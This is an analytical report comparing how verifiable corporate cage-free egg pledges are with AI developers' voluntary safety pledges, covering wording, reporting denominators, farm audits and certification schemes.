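# Verifying cage-free egg commitments and AI developers' safety pledges

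## What the two kinds of pledge are and what it takes to check one

A cage-free egg pledge is a public promise by a food company that it will, by some date, buy or sell only eggs from hens that live outside cages. An AI safety pledge is a public promise by a company that builds advanced AI models about how it will test them, secure them and, in some cases, withhold them. ("Commitment" means the same thing as "pledge" here.) Companies make both kinds of pledge voluntarily, and for the most part no regulator enforces them. Campaigners have won egg pledges from thousands of companies, so some people who worry about AI see those pledges as an example to follow. Whether the same approach would work for AI depends largely on whether outsiders can check that companies keep their promises. The common view, which this report tests, is that anyone can audit an egg pledge, whereas AI developers make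 vague promises and then grade themselves.

### How campaigners won the egg pledges

A decade ago most American laying hens lived in battery cages, rows of small wire enclosures that typically give each bird less floor space than a sheet of letter paper. Cage-free hens can move about a barn or a multi-level aviary, but they do not necessarily have access to the outdoors. Their space, perches and litter depend on the standard the buyer or certifier has adopted.

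Corporate campaigns changed this. A corporate campaign is an organised effort to press one company, or to work with it, until it changes a policy. According to *Corporate campaigns determining the scale of the ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the method began with a trade union's fight against the textile maker J.P. Stevens between 1976 and 1980.

Animal advocates were slow to focus on corporate pledges. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* is a useful short account of the American egg campaigns, but it comes from an interested party. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $3 million to four of the groups involved (The Humane League, Mercy for Animals, the Humane Society of the United States and Compassion in World Farming USA). Between 2005 and 2011, advocates won cage-free policies on university campuses,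 early promises from a few companies such as Unilever, and a 2008 California ballot measure that effectively banned battery cages. The Humane Society then agreed with the United Egg Producers, the industry's trade association, to ask Congress to require larger "enriched" cages nationwide. Congress refused, the deal fell apart in 2014, and the advocates turned to the companies that buy eggs.

Advocates asked every company to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Most of the large groups agreed to press only this issue, so companies no longer received several competing requests. Before a campaign, advocates tried to meet the company and show it their plans, and many companies signed at that point. Those that held out faced street protests, petitions, online videos, advertisements around their headquarters, shareholder resolutions and, in the hardest cases, letters from film stars. The food-service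 companies Aramark and Sodexo signed in early 2015. McDonald's followed that September, Taco Bell and Wendy's in the months after, and the big grocers, including Walmart and Kroger, in 2016. Open Philanthropy counted over 200 American companies that had signed. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that their pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or some 70% of the country's non-organic flock.

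Each pledge needed a date because egg producers had barns to rebuild. Most companies gave themselves a decade, according to The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026), which is why many deadlines fell together. On its campaign page, The Humane League (2026) counts hundreds of companies whose pledges came due in 2025. Kroger, for example, pledged to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025 and missed the deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* (2026).

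Meanwhile, the campaigns had spread abroad. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition dating from 2016 that coordinates pressure on multinationals, had 96 member groups covering 68 countries by mid-2025. Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), which summarizes a history the funder commissioned, puts the number of companies with pledges worldwide at over 3,400. Some pledges cover every country where the company trades. In LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release, animal advocates name ten multinationals, including Kraft Heinz, Marriott, Sodexo and Unilever, that each promised to source only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025.

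It is less certain how much of this the campaigners caused. Open Philanthropy is confident that the pledges would not have happened without them, but concedes that much or all of the success may have been inevitable once the first companies had signed, which was before its own money arrived. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that peaks in the number of pledges do not prove that outreach produced them, because laws changed too. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012, and ten American states have banned them or restricted the sale of caged eggs. These laws also make pledges harder to check, because a grocer in a state that forbids the sale of caged eggs keeps its pledge there merely by obeying the law.

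### How the AI pledges arose

AI developers' safety pledges came about differently. Governments called the companies together, and the companies agreed on the wording with officials or wrote it themselves. No protest movement took the same demand to each company.

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that effectively give anyone who copies them the model itself.

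Individual developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. The level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt is called the capability threshold. These promises depend on test results, whereas an egg pledge in its plain form commits the company to a result by a set date.

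Governments then asked for such frameworks across the industry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each pledged to publish a framework, to define the thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The latest AI safety pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers. The companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, including to make sure they do not break into other people's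 computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

### Who drew the comparison

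In August 2023, Jamie Harris presented the egg campaigns as a lesson for AI safety in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a former Humane League campaigner replied. Tyler Johnston used to run corporate campaigns for farmed chickens at The Humane League. He told Amber in *Tyler Johnston on helping farmed animals* that the group ran public awareness campaigns to get companies to make commitments about the animals in their supply chains. In 2024 he set up The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that applies the same pressure to AI companies.

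When Johnston appealed for funds, he said the best argument for his project was that this kind of work had succeeded in other movements, almost nobody was doing it for catastrophic AI risks, and he had done it for animals. He acknowledged that his first campaign, which called on an AI coding startup to test for dangerous capabilities, led the company to release only an acceptable use policy, much less than he had asked for. On the first day of the Paris summit, when the Seoul promises came due, he published a report card on each company's framework, the kind of public record that egg campaigners keep, and said he was disappointed by both the compliance and the quality. Later, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, he discussed how the watchdog tactics of animal rights groups might work against AI companies.

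Holden Karnofsky has made a prominent version of the comparison. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it while it was funding the egg campaigns. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, the host asked him why anyone should work on individual companies when government could make rules for all of them. Karnofsky answered with the example of the egg campaigns. When Open Philanthropy took up farm animal welfare, he recalled, many activists were staging protests with fake blood or handing out leaflets for veganism, and were probably hoping for an eventual ban on factory farming. He said the groups that asked companies for one pledge did better. Ten protesters would turn up, the company would dislike the publicity, and it would sign. He put adherence at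 about half, maybe more, and called the programme the most successful that Open Philanthropy had run.

Karnofsky recommended "a similar but not identical model for AI", with conditions that people who repeat the example tend to leave out. Pledges of this sort work only where a measure is cheap for the company and still does some real good, and campaigners have to settle for improvement. Somebody must also work out the measure beforehand, as advocates did with the cage-free standard, and Karnofsky thinks much of that work remains to be done for AI. He sees no route to a low level of AI risk without an important role for government. Critics have objected that one developer acting less cautiously could undo the caution of all the rest, which no single egg buyer can do.

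### Why looking at the egg is not enough

A shopper can compare egg prices and look for cracks before buying, and she learns how the eggs taste by eating them, but she doesn't learn how the hen lived. Economists distinguish search qualities, which buyers can judge before the purchase, from experience qualities, which they can judge after it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using what they bought. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so he never learns whether he needed the operation.

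"Cage-free" is a credence quality, meaning that buyers can't verify it even after eating the eggs. Suppose a seller saves s on each carton by passing off caged eggs as cage-free, is caught with probability q, and loses L if caught. A seller who cares only about money gains by cheating whenever s is greater than q × L. If customers are the only inspectors, q is close to zero, and even a very large penalty does little to deter cheating. Inspection raises q, but if sellers who are caught face no consequences, L is zero and inspection doesn't deter cheating either.

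People who use an AI model are in much the same position, because a chatbot gives the same answers whether or not its developer ran the tests it promised. Some of the promises concern models that nobody outside the company has used yet, or steps the company would take in a situation that has not arisen. The public can check other promises. In February 2025, for example, anyone could see whether a given signatory of the Seoul commitments had published a framework.

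### Five questions to ask of a pledge

A pledge is verifiable when someone other than the company can establish, from evidence, whether the company kept it. That is a separate matter from its being kept. Companies break verifiable pledges, and a company may faithfully keep one that no outsider is able to verify. To find out how verifiable a pledge is, one has to ask:

1. What exactly did the company promise, by when, and for which countries, products or models?
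2. What evidence would settle whether it did so, and does that evidence exist in a form that someone could examine?
3. Who inspects the evidence?
4. Where is the result on record, so that others can find it and compare companies?
5. What follows if the company breaks the promise or withdraws it?

A pledge can do well on one of these and badly on another. IHG and Marriott, two of the hotel groups in the advocates' release that LiveNews.co.nz carried, both promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025, and both published their results. IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels were in line with its commitment in 2025. Marriott reports that 90.84% of egg spending at the US properties it manages was cage-free that year. The two figures can't be compared directly because one is a share of hotels and the other is a share of spending. Both are also self-reported.

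Auditors classify checks by who does the inspecting. In a first-party check, the company examines its own conduct. For example, an egg producer counts its own hens, a restaurant chain adds up its own invoices, or an AI developer tests its own model and publishes the findings in a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that accompanies a release. In a second-party check, a customer or partner with a stake in the result inspects the company, as when a supermarket sends staff to a supplier's farm or a business tests a model before building a product on it. A third-party check is done by a body independent of both. The usual example in the egg trade is a certifier, which sends an inspector to check the farm against a written standard and, if the farm passes, states that it meets the standard.

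These labels need care in the egg trade because the company that made the pledge usually doesn't keep the hens. A third-party certificate for a farm establishes how its hens live, but the only evidence of what share of a hotel group's eggs came from that farm may be the hotel group's own count. Independence is also a matter of degree, since the businesses a certifier inspects normally pay its fees.

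In the White House accord of 2026, the internal oversight team is a first-party check. So is the board committee, although it is described as "independent", because the board belongs to the company. Only the external auditor or evaluator could count as a third party. The accord doesn't establish a common one, so each company is apparently free to choose its own.

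## How precisely each pledge says what would count as keeping it

An outsider who wants to check a promise needs to find four things in it. The condition is what must be true, such as hens living without cages. The coverage is the countries, sites, products or models the condition applies to. The date is when the condition must start to hold. The unit of measurement is what one counts to measure the company's progress, such as eggs, dollars, hotels or models.

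Some egg pledges say fairly precisely what would count as keeping them. Radisson Hotel Group (2019) promised that by 2025 it would source 100% of its eggs, "shell, liquid and egg products", from cage-free sources for its entire global portfolio. Liquid egg, which caterers buy in large amounts, is egg that a processor has already broken out of the shell. AI pledges vary more in precision, from the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework to the 2023 White House promise to protect model weights.

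| | Radisson's eggs | Publishing a framework (Seoul) | Protecting weights (White House, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Eggs come from cage-free sources | A framework with risk thresholds is public | The company invests in security |
| Coverage | Shell, liquid and egg products, all hotels | The company's most capable general-purpose models | Proprietary and unreleased weights |
| Date | 2025 | February 2025 | None |
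| Unit | Share of eggs | One document per company | None |

As written, the Seoul promise to publish is as definite as the egg pledge. The promise about model weights has no date or unit of measurement, and almost any spending on security would satisfy its condition.

### What counts as cage-free

The United States has no single legal definition of "cage-free". The Department of Agriculture's definition applies to consumer cartons that carry its grade mark, and requires that the hens have unlimited food and water and "the freedom to roam during the laying cycle". Producers choose whether to pay for grading, so the definition does not cover every carton, nor does it cover the liquid egg that a hotel buys in bulk.

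Some states go further. California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, requires scratch areas, perches, nest boxes and dust-bathing areas. It also requires that farm workers be able to stand in the hens' space while looking after them, which rules out anything resembling a cage. California took its space figures from the United Egg Producers, whose cage-free guidelines are the main industry standard. Those guidelines require at least one square foot of usable floor per hen in a multi-level aviary, and one and a half in a single-level barn with litter across the whole floor.

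The European Union sorts eggs differently and has no legal class called "cage-free". Every fresh table egg sold there carries a code for the hen's housing: 0 for organic, 1 for free-range, 2 for barn and 3 for cage. A European buyer who promises cage-free eggs has in effect promised codes 0 to 2. A barn may hold at most nine hens per square metre of usable area, so each hen has at least about 1,111 square centimetres, roughly a fifth more than the American aviary minimum. Two companies that keep the same worldwide promise may therefore buy eggs from hens with noticeably different amounts of room.

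The enriched cage is the most common borderline case. It is larger than a battery cage and contains a nest, some litter and a perch. It is the only kind of cage that EU law still permits, at 750 square centimetres per hen, but both EU and Californian rules treat it as a cage. Food companies sometimes return to it when supply is short. The caterer Aramark wrote in its *Responsible Sourcing Progress and Priorities* (2026) that where cage-free eggs are hard to obtain it "may consider parallel programs" such as enriched cages and credits (certificates that pay for cage-free production somewhere else), and that it would report openly on any it used. If a company counted these programs in its cage-free percentage instead of reporting them separately, it would change what counts as keeping the pledge without changing the pledge's wording.

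Combination houses, or "combi-cages", are harder to classify. The *Egg Sourcing Policy* (2022) of Bidfood, a British food wholesaler, describes them as multi-tiered structures with doors. Hens can roam as they would in an aviary when the doors are open, but the structure works as a conventional cage when they are shut. California excludes convertible cages by name. Under the American grade-mark wording, their classification seems to depend on what the farmer does with the doors while the hens are laying, which an inspector can observe only on the day of a visit.

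A company can define much of what would count as keeping its pledge by naming another organization's written standard. Compass Group (2026), another large caterer, says its eggs are certified by Humane Farm Animal Care, an American nonprofit whose standard for laying hens does not allow cages. Compass also reports that 86% of the eggs it buys are cage-free, so the certificate can't apply to the other 14%.

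### Whether an egg pledge is a yes-or-no matter

Four of the ten multinationals in the advocates' release on LiveNews.co.nz have published similar global cage-free figures: 68% for Aramark, 70.03% for Marriott, 72% for Radisson and 72.6% for IHG. Ranking them would mean very little, because each company counted something different.

Aramark counts only some of its eggs towards its pledge. In 2017 it extended the pledge to shell and liquid eggs in all 19 countries where it then operated, and Compassion in Food Business (2017) put its purchases at over 300 million eggs a year. Aramark's sourcing policy (Aramark, 2024) limits its purchasing promises to "controlled spend", which includes contracted products from authorised suppliers. A footnote excludes egg used as an ingredient, such as in prebaked or prepackaged products. Mondelēz, the biscuit and snack maker, is also among the ten, and presumably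 buys most of its egg for use as an ingredient. If an Aramark canteen sells a packaged Mondelēz cake, the egg in it falls under Mondelēz's pledge and not Aramark's.

An earlier version was even looser. Aramark (2022) wrote that it intended to buy only cage-free eggs but that stocking problems "may result in an unplanned percentage of conventional egg spend". At the end of 2021 its global cage-free share was 61%, so the unplanned percentage was 39%. Aramark set no limit on that percentage, so it is hard to say what figure would have broken the pledge.

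Aramark's history also shows why a pledge needs to say that its deadline means "from this day on", which few pledges do. In 2017 Aramark was said to have served only cage-free shell eggs in the United States since 2015. For its 2025 fiscal year it reported 54%, and it attributed its difficulties partly to avian influenza. Someone checking the American shell-egg promise would have marked it as kept in 2017 and broken in 2026, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same purchases.

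The type of egg matters as much as the year. In Canada, 96% of the shell eggs that Aramark bought were cage-free, against 8% of the liquid and 3% of the further processed, which made 37% overall. Compass reports 58% for shell eggs, 89% for liquid and 86% in total. If those two types make up the whole, the total comes out right only if shell eggs are about a tenth of what Compass buys:

58x + 89(1 − x) = 86, so x = 3/31 ≈ 0.10

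A promise limited to shell eggs would leave out nine-tenths of Compass's egg purchases. If Compass switched all its remaining shell eggs to cage-free, its overall cage-free share would rise by only about four percentage points.

Companies that use egg as an ingredient set very different thresholds for which products their pledges cover. *Statement on cage-free eggs*, from the airline caterer gategroup, covers shell eggs, liquid eggs and mixes that are more than 80% egg. *Delivering on our cage-free egg commitment* (2026), from the American frozen-food maker CJ Schwan's, covers any product that is more than 5% egg by weight. A filling that is one-third egg would count for CJ Schwan's but not for gategroup. CJ Schwan's announced that it had met its goal at the end of 2025, partly by changing recipes. Using less egg spares some hens, but a product that drops from 6% egg to 4% also leaves the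 pledge and can then contain caged eggs without breaking it. The company did not publish how many products it had reformulated in this way.

When The Humane League approached IHG, the hotel group promised a policy that, according to Asia Travel Tips, would affect all eggs used across its global estate. But in its *2025 ESG Databook*, IHG counts cage-free hotels, not eggs. It classes a hotel as cage-free if the hotel belongs to a brand for which IHG has set a cage-free or free-range egg standard, is in a market that regulates cage-free eggs, or serves no eggs.

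The last test is reasonable, since a hotel that serves no eggs buys none from caged hens, but a group could raise its score by adding hotels without breakfast. The brand test has a larger effect. Between 2024 and 2025, as IHG introduced new cage-free brand standards in Canada, the aligned share of its hotels there rose from 7.6% to 73.6%. The increase shows that far more hotels are now subject to a rule. Their kitchens may well have changed their orders too, but a hotel counts under this test either way.

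Marriott's unit is money. Its 2018 pledge, as set out by Naguib (2018), in *Decision Maker Response*, covered all shell and liquid eggs at every owned, managed and franchised property by the end of 2025. In Marriott's *2026 Serve 360 Report* (2026) the result is 70.03% of total egg spend at managed and franchised properties, "based on available data". Cage-free eggs usually cost more, so their share of spending exceeds their share of eggs. If s is the share of spending and a cage-free egg costs p times as much as a caged one, the share of eggs is:

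e = s / (s + p(1 − s))

If cage-free eggs account for 70.03% of Marriott's egg spending and cost 25% more than caged eggs, they would make up about 65% of the eggs it buys. That share would be about 61% if they cost 50% more, and 54% if they cost twice as much. When disease pushes the price of caged eggs above that of cage-free ones, the share of spending understates the share of eggs. Marriott also has no data for the Middle East, where it says cage-free eggs are hard to get.

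Radisson's figures show what the denominator can do. Radisson gives 72% for the hotels that reported and 40% for all its hotels. If the same cage-free hotels are behind both percentages, then the share of hotels that reported is 0.40 / 0.72, or about 56%. So out of every 100 Radisson hotels:

- 40 reported and were cage-free
- 16 reported and were not
- 44 did not report

The true figure is 40% if none of the 44 hotels that didn't reply uses cage-free eggs, and 84% if all of them do. The 72% figure is right only if these hotels use cage-free eggs at the same rate as those that replied, which seems optimistic because a hotel with nothing good to report has less reason to reply. Some may not know whether their eggs are cage-free. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* summarises a small interview study in which researchers found that many hotel companies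 lack the systems to track this, particularly outside the United States and the EU.

Some pledges don't make clear what the company has promised to do. In Choice Hotels' *Cage-Free Eggs*, the company commits to provide its hotels with suppliers of cage-free eggs, "in order to" source 100% cage-free by 2025. On a strict reading, Choice keeps this promise by giving its hotels a list of suppliers, whatever the hotels then buy. The English text covers "egg products", but the Portuguese translation on the same page covers products that contain eggs as ingredients, a much wider category.

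The four big companies have still fallen short, since each promised 100%, each reports well below that, and no choice of denominator turns 68% or 72.6% into success. When a company admits falling short, judging an egg pledge is close to a yes-or-no matter. The wording causes trouble when a company announces that it has finished. The unit would then matter less for Marriott, because 100% of egg spending would also be 100% of eggs. It would still matter for IHG, because every hotel could be aligned while some still cooked caged eggs. For CJ Schwan's, whether the pledge has been kept depends entirely on the 5% line.

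### What would show a breach of an AI pledge

AI pledges differ too much for "vague" to describe them all well. It is more useful to ask what would show that a company had broken each promise.

Some promises concern acts that leave a public trace. The seven companies at the White House in 2023 promised to publish a report for each significant new model within the scope of the agreement, covering their safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on risks to society and the results of adversarial testing. If a company releases such a model without a report, outsiders can see that it has broken its word. The same goes for the frameworks due in February 2025. But the 2023 promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they allowed a company to release a model that only matched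 those, and publish no report. Aramark's "controlled spend" limits its pledge in much the same way, and a casual reader is just as likely to miss either limit.

Other promises concern acts inside the company, most plainly the protection of model weights. The 2023 text is more specific than its opening words suggest, because it also covers limiting access to people whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats and storing the weights in a suitably secure environment. A company either does these things or doesn't, but outsiders would normally learn of a failure only through a leak or a whistleblower. From outside, a company with poor security and good luck looks the same as one with good security. Most of the White House accord of September 2026 also falls into this group, because the monitoring it calls for happens inside the company.

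A promise can also depend on a judgement. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with high capability in a dangerous field. The companies at Seoul referred to risks that are "adequately mitigated". Even an outsider with access to every company document could be unable to settle whether the safeguards were sufficient, since two competent people might read the same evidence and disagree. Campaigners would not have accepted a promise to house hens sufficiently well as a cage-free pledge.

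Some of the developers' duties begin only when a model crosses a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the threshold for high biological capability when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Until a model crosses the threshold, the developer keeps the pledge without doing anything, just as IHG's hotels without eggs do. But anyone can see whether a hotel serves breakfast, whereas the developer tests its own model and declares whether it has crossed the threshold. An egg pledge takes effect on a calendar date, which the company cannot reinterpret.

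Finally, under the Seoul pledge, developers promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its risks stay above the company's thresholds. This promise matters most to people who worry about catastrophe, and it is the hardest to check. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards work, and development, unlike deployment, is not public. The promise also has no end date, so the most a checker could report on any given day is that no one has yet shown a breach.

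A few AI promises, mainly promises to publish, are easier to check than Radisson's or IHG's egg pledge, because one only needs to look for a document. The usual contrast between egg pledges and AI pledges is therefore only partly right. The AI promises that are easy to check also tend to be the ones that require the least of the company.

### Rewriting one AI pledge

It is worth trying to give an AI pledge the four missing parts, to see what it costs. The promise to invest in safeguards for model weights might become, with figures chosen only for illustration:

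> From 1 July 2027, no more than 40 people will be able to copy the full weights of any model we have trained with more than 10^26 operations and have not released openly. Two of them must approve every copy. Once a year, a security firm that we will name in advance will try to steal the weights. Within 60 days we will publish whether it succeeded, and how many people had access on the last day of each month.

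The pledge now limits access to 40 people and requires a yearly test in which someone tries to steal a model. It covers every unreleased model trained with more than a given amount of computation, the same threshold California used to define a frontier model in its 2025 law. It also has a start date, and compliance can be checked by counting people and attempted break-ins. An outsider still could not count the people with access, but an auditor could, and anyone could see if a report was missing.

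The rewritten pledge has several drawbacks. The old wording was loose enough to cover threats that nobody had thought of, but a company could meet every term of the new one and still lose the weights to a thief who found a flaw in the computer chips. The figure of 40 gives a company a reason to manipulate the count, for instance by letting several people share one account. The computing threshold will be too high if smaller models become dangerous. Publishing a successful break-in would show real attackers that the defences were weak, so the company would want to repair them first, and the pledge would need terms for that delay. The company might also refuse to sign, though a refusal would give outsiders information that the 2023 signatures did not.

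A developer could instead promise that nobody will steal its model weights. This promise is short and covers every method of theft. But stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the company may never find out about the theft.

### When the checkable thing is a stand-in

The more general objection to checkable wording is that it swaps the thing people care about for something easier to measure. Advocates for hens care about suffering, but buyers can't check suffering on an invoice, so the pledge specifies housing. Open Philanthropy cites an estimate from the Welfare Footprint Project, a research group that tries to measure animals' pain in hours, that moving hens from cages to cage-free aviaries cuts their time in "disabling pain" by 64% and in "hurtful pain" by 57%. If the estimate is right, these reductions are large but leave more than a third of the disabling pain in place. Hens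 in aviaries can still break bones and peck each other, and a badly run barn can meet the floor-space rule. Hatcheries also kill male chicks because they do not lay eggs, and a cage-free pledge does not change that.

Publishing a system card is a weaker stand-in for AI safety than going cage-free is for hen welfare. Replacing cages with aviaries changes a hen's life, even if other problems remain, whereas publishing a system card does not itself make a model less dangerous. A developer could publish an honest, thorough card showing that its model helps people make weapons, release the model anyway, and still keep its promise to publish. The card is useful only if somebody reads it and can act on it. The Welfare Footprint Project estimates how much going cage-free achieves, but it is hard to see how anyone would work out the corresponding number for a system card.

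This is a reason not to treat a kept pledge as proof of safety or good welfare. It seems a weaker argument against checkable pledges, because a vague promise to treat hens well or develop AI responsibly has the right goal but gives nobody a way to tell whether the company is even trying. A sensible campaigner would want a checkable measure that improves welfare or safety by a known amount. Karnofsky thinks most of the work of developing such measures for AI is still to be done.

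### Vagueness as a risk and as a reason to give up

The former Humane League campaigner who replied to Jamie Harris in 2023 made this point from experience. He wrote that food companies are happy to say they care about animals and will strive to give them good lives, but are much more reluctant to promise to meet the United Egg Producers' cage-free guidelines, because a definite promise exposes them to liability. He worried that the promises AI developers were then willing to make, including those they had just made at the White House, were similarly vague. Campaigners who wanted a company to accept outside audits would have to specify what the audits were, who would conduct them and which models they would cover. He gathered from conversations with policy people that nobody had worked this out.

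Harris asked the campaigner whether he meant that vague wording was a danger campaigns should look out for, or that it made such campaigns much less promising. Harris agreed with the first claim but not the second. The campaigner said he meant both. He thought AI might be a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which it takes time to learn what controls a new technology needs, and by then those controls are harder to impose.

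Later events give some support to both Harris and the campaigner. The Seoul promise to publish frameworks supports Harris, since it was specific enough for Tyler Johnston to grade the companies on the day it was due. But the signatories of the September 2026 accord still have to work out their standards, which supports the campaigner.

The campaigner also suggested a way around the problem, based on campaigns about chickens raised for meat. Advocates wanted companies to switch to slower-growing breeds before anyone knew which breeds were best. So they got companies to promise that by 2024 they would use whichever breeds a certifier, Global Animal Partnership, approved once research at the University of Guelph had finished. Before suitable evaluations exist, an AI developer could likewise promise to put all its new models through evaluations that a trusted body approves, and to publish the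 results. The campaigner preferred such a body to any single testing group because developers would be unwilling to commit to one group forever and campaigners would worry that its standards might slip.

In its 2024 policy, Aramark asked its American and Canadian suppliers to move by 2026 to higher-welfare breeds approved under the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of demands that animal groups drew up together. The wording was specific enough for Aramark to measure its progress every year. Its interim target for 2025 was 5% of spending on chicken in the United States and Canada, and it reported 1% for the United States that fiscal year.

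## How a cage-free claim is checked from the hen house to the company's report

Suppose an American hotel, part of a group with a cage-free pledge, orders a case of shell eggs for frying and a carton of liquid egg for the breakfast buffet from its food distributor. The hens live on a farm that the hotel has never dealt with. A packing plant washes, grades and boxes the shell eggs, and a processor breaks and pasteurises the rest. The distributor delivers both with an invoice. At the end of the year, the hotel group adds up its invoices and publishes the percentage of its eggs that were cage-free. That figure is right only if everyone along the way kept caged and cage-free eggs apart and passed on honest records.

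### Inside the barn

Checking a cage-free claim starts with a written housing standard. Three private certification schemes are common in the United States: UEP Certified, run by the United Egg Producers; Certified Humane, run by Humane Farm Animal Care; and American Humane Certified, run by the charity American Humane. All three publish their rules for how certified farms must keep hens.

However, a supplier can truthfully describe its eggs as "UEP Certified" even if the hens live in cages. United Egg Producers' *UEP Certified third party audits verify program compliance* (2021) describes two audit standards, one for conventional cages and one for cage-free barns, each with its own logo. The programme as a whole covers more than 90% of American eggs, according to United Egg Producers' *Cage-Free Housing Animal Welfare Guidelines for U.S. Egg Laying Flocks* (2023). That is about twice the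 share that comes from cage-free hens, so the hotel needs to see "Cage-Free" after "UEP Certified".

The next step is the farm audit. For UEP Certified, inspectors from one of two private firms, FACTA and Validus, or from the Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Marketing Service audit every certified egg company each calendar year, with seven days' notice. Certified Humane sends its own inspectors. Under Humane Farm Animal Care's *Program/Policy Manual* (2019), an inspector interviews the manager and workers, reads the farm's records (including those from vets and feed suppliers), watches how staff handle the birds, and completes a checklist covering each item of the standard.

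A yearly audit of a company is not a yearly visit to every barn. United Egg Producers' *Cage-Free Egg Production in the US* (2023) sets the three schemes side by side:

| | UEP Certified | Certified Humane | American Humane Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barns audited after entry | Half the farms and half the barns, at random, every year | All every year, or the producer's own audits plus 10% | All within three years, about a third each year |
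| Notice | 7 days | Months | Months |
| To pass | 90%, with no automatic failure | A plan to correct every missed point | 85%, with a plan for missed points |

If UEP auditors visit half the farms each year and inspect half the barns on those farms, they see a quarter of all barns annually. If each year's draw is independent, a particular barn has a (3/4)³, or about 42%, chance of going three years without a visit, compared with zero under American Humane's rotation.

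This is a trade association's account of its competitors, and it omits that Humane Farm Animal Care's manual also provides for unannounced inspections, with no more than 24 hours' warning. The pass marks are also hard to compare because they depend on how inspectors award points. American Humane's *Animal Welfare Standards Audit Tool* (2021) gives a farm either full marks for an item or none, so a barn that narrowly misses a requirement loses as many points as one that ignores it.

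A week's notice gives a producer time to remove dead birds and air a barn, but not to replace rows of cages with an aviary. In the California Department of Food and Agriculture's (CDFA) *Shell Egg Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), egg producers on the committee questioned the need to inspect the same buildings annually, saying that barn structures last 15 years or more and seldom change. CDFA's *Egg Producer On-Site Inspection* guidance still requires a visit at least once every 12 months.

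The producers also noted that auditors in cage-free barns do not count the birds individually, and suggested that such an audit could therefore be done from a desk. They are right that an inspector can't count tens of thousands of loose hens, but that doesn't make a visit unnecessary. An aviary with 50,000 square feet of usable floor may hold 50,000 hens at one square foot each. If the farmer puts in 55,000, each has about 0.91 square feet, and a visitor would not notice. The inspector has to work from delivery notes and death records, and can check those against the number of eggs shipped. A hen lays at most about one egg a day, so a barn that has 50,000 hens on paper but ships 53,000 eggs a day either holds extra hens or is shipping eggs laid elsewhere.

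Doors that can shut hens in, like those on combination houses, also make a cage-free claim harder to check. According to the United Egg Producers' comparison, one scheme lets farmers shut hens in for up to six weeks while young hens learn to use the nests, and another allows it only for treatment. An inspector who finds the doors closed has to find out how long they have been closed, and the farmer keeps the log.

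Under UEP Certified, some faults fail a farm whatever its score, including breaking the space rule, mixing certified with non-certified eggs, and wilful abuse. The company then has 30 days to fix the faults before a second audit, which it pays for and which covers only the points it lost. If it fails again, one United Egg Producers employee and two people who are not egg producers decide whether it keeps its certificate. Certified Humane also allows 30 days to fix minor faults. It can revoke a certificate for a major fault or deliberate misrepresentation, and the farm must then show six months of good conduct before reapplying. In both schemes, most failures lead to a correction that outsiders never hear about.

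### What the certificate proves

Humane Farm Animal Care publishes lists of the companies it certifies and those it no longer certifies, but it keeps inspection reports confidential. United Egg Producers is not allowed to share an audit without the producer's written consent, and it refers customers who want a copy to the producer. So an outsider can usually find out that a farm company passed, but not by how much or which barns the auditors entered.

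The hotel may also find the Department of Agriculture's grade mark, a shield, on the carton. Packers may put "cage free" beside it only if the department has verified the housing. *Amendments to QAD 709* (Hendricks, 2025), a memo by the department's national egg supervisor, changed the verification process. A government employee still makes the first visit to each new layer house, or watches live video from inside it during an outbreak of bird flu, with a second check once the outbreak subsides. After that, the house must be verified every year, but the department now accepts a certificate from a private scheme. The change was meant to bring fewer people into contact with live birds, since visitors can carry disease between farms.

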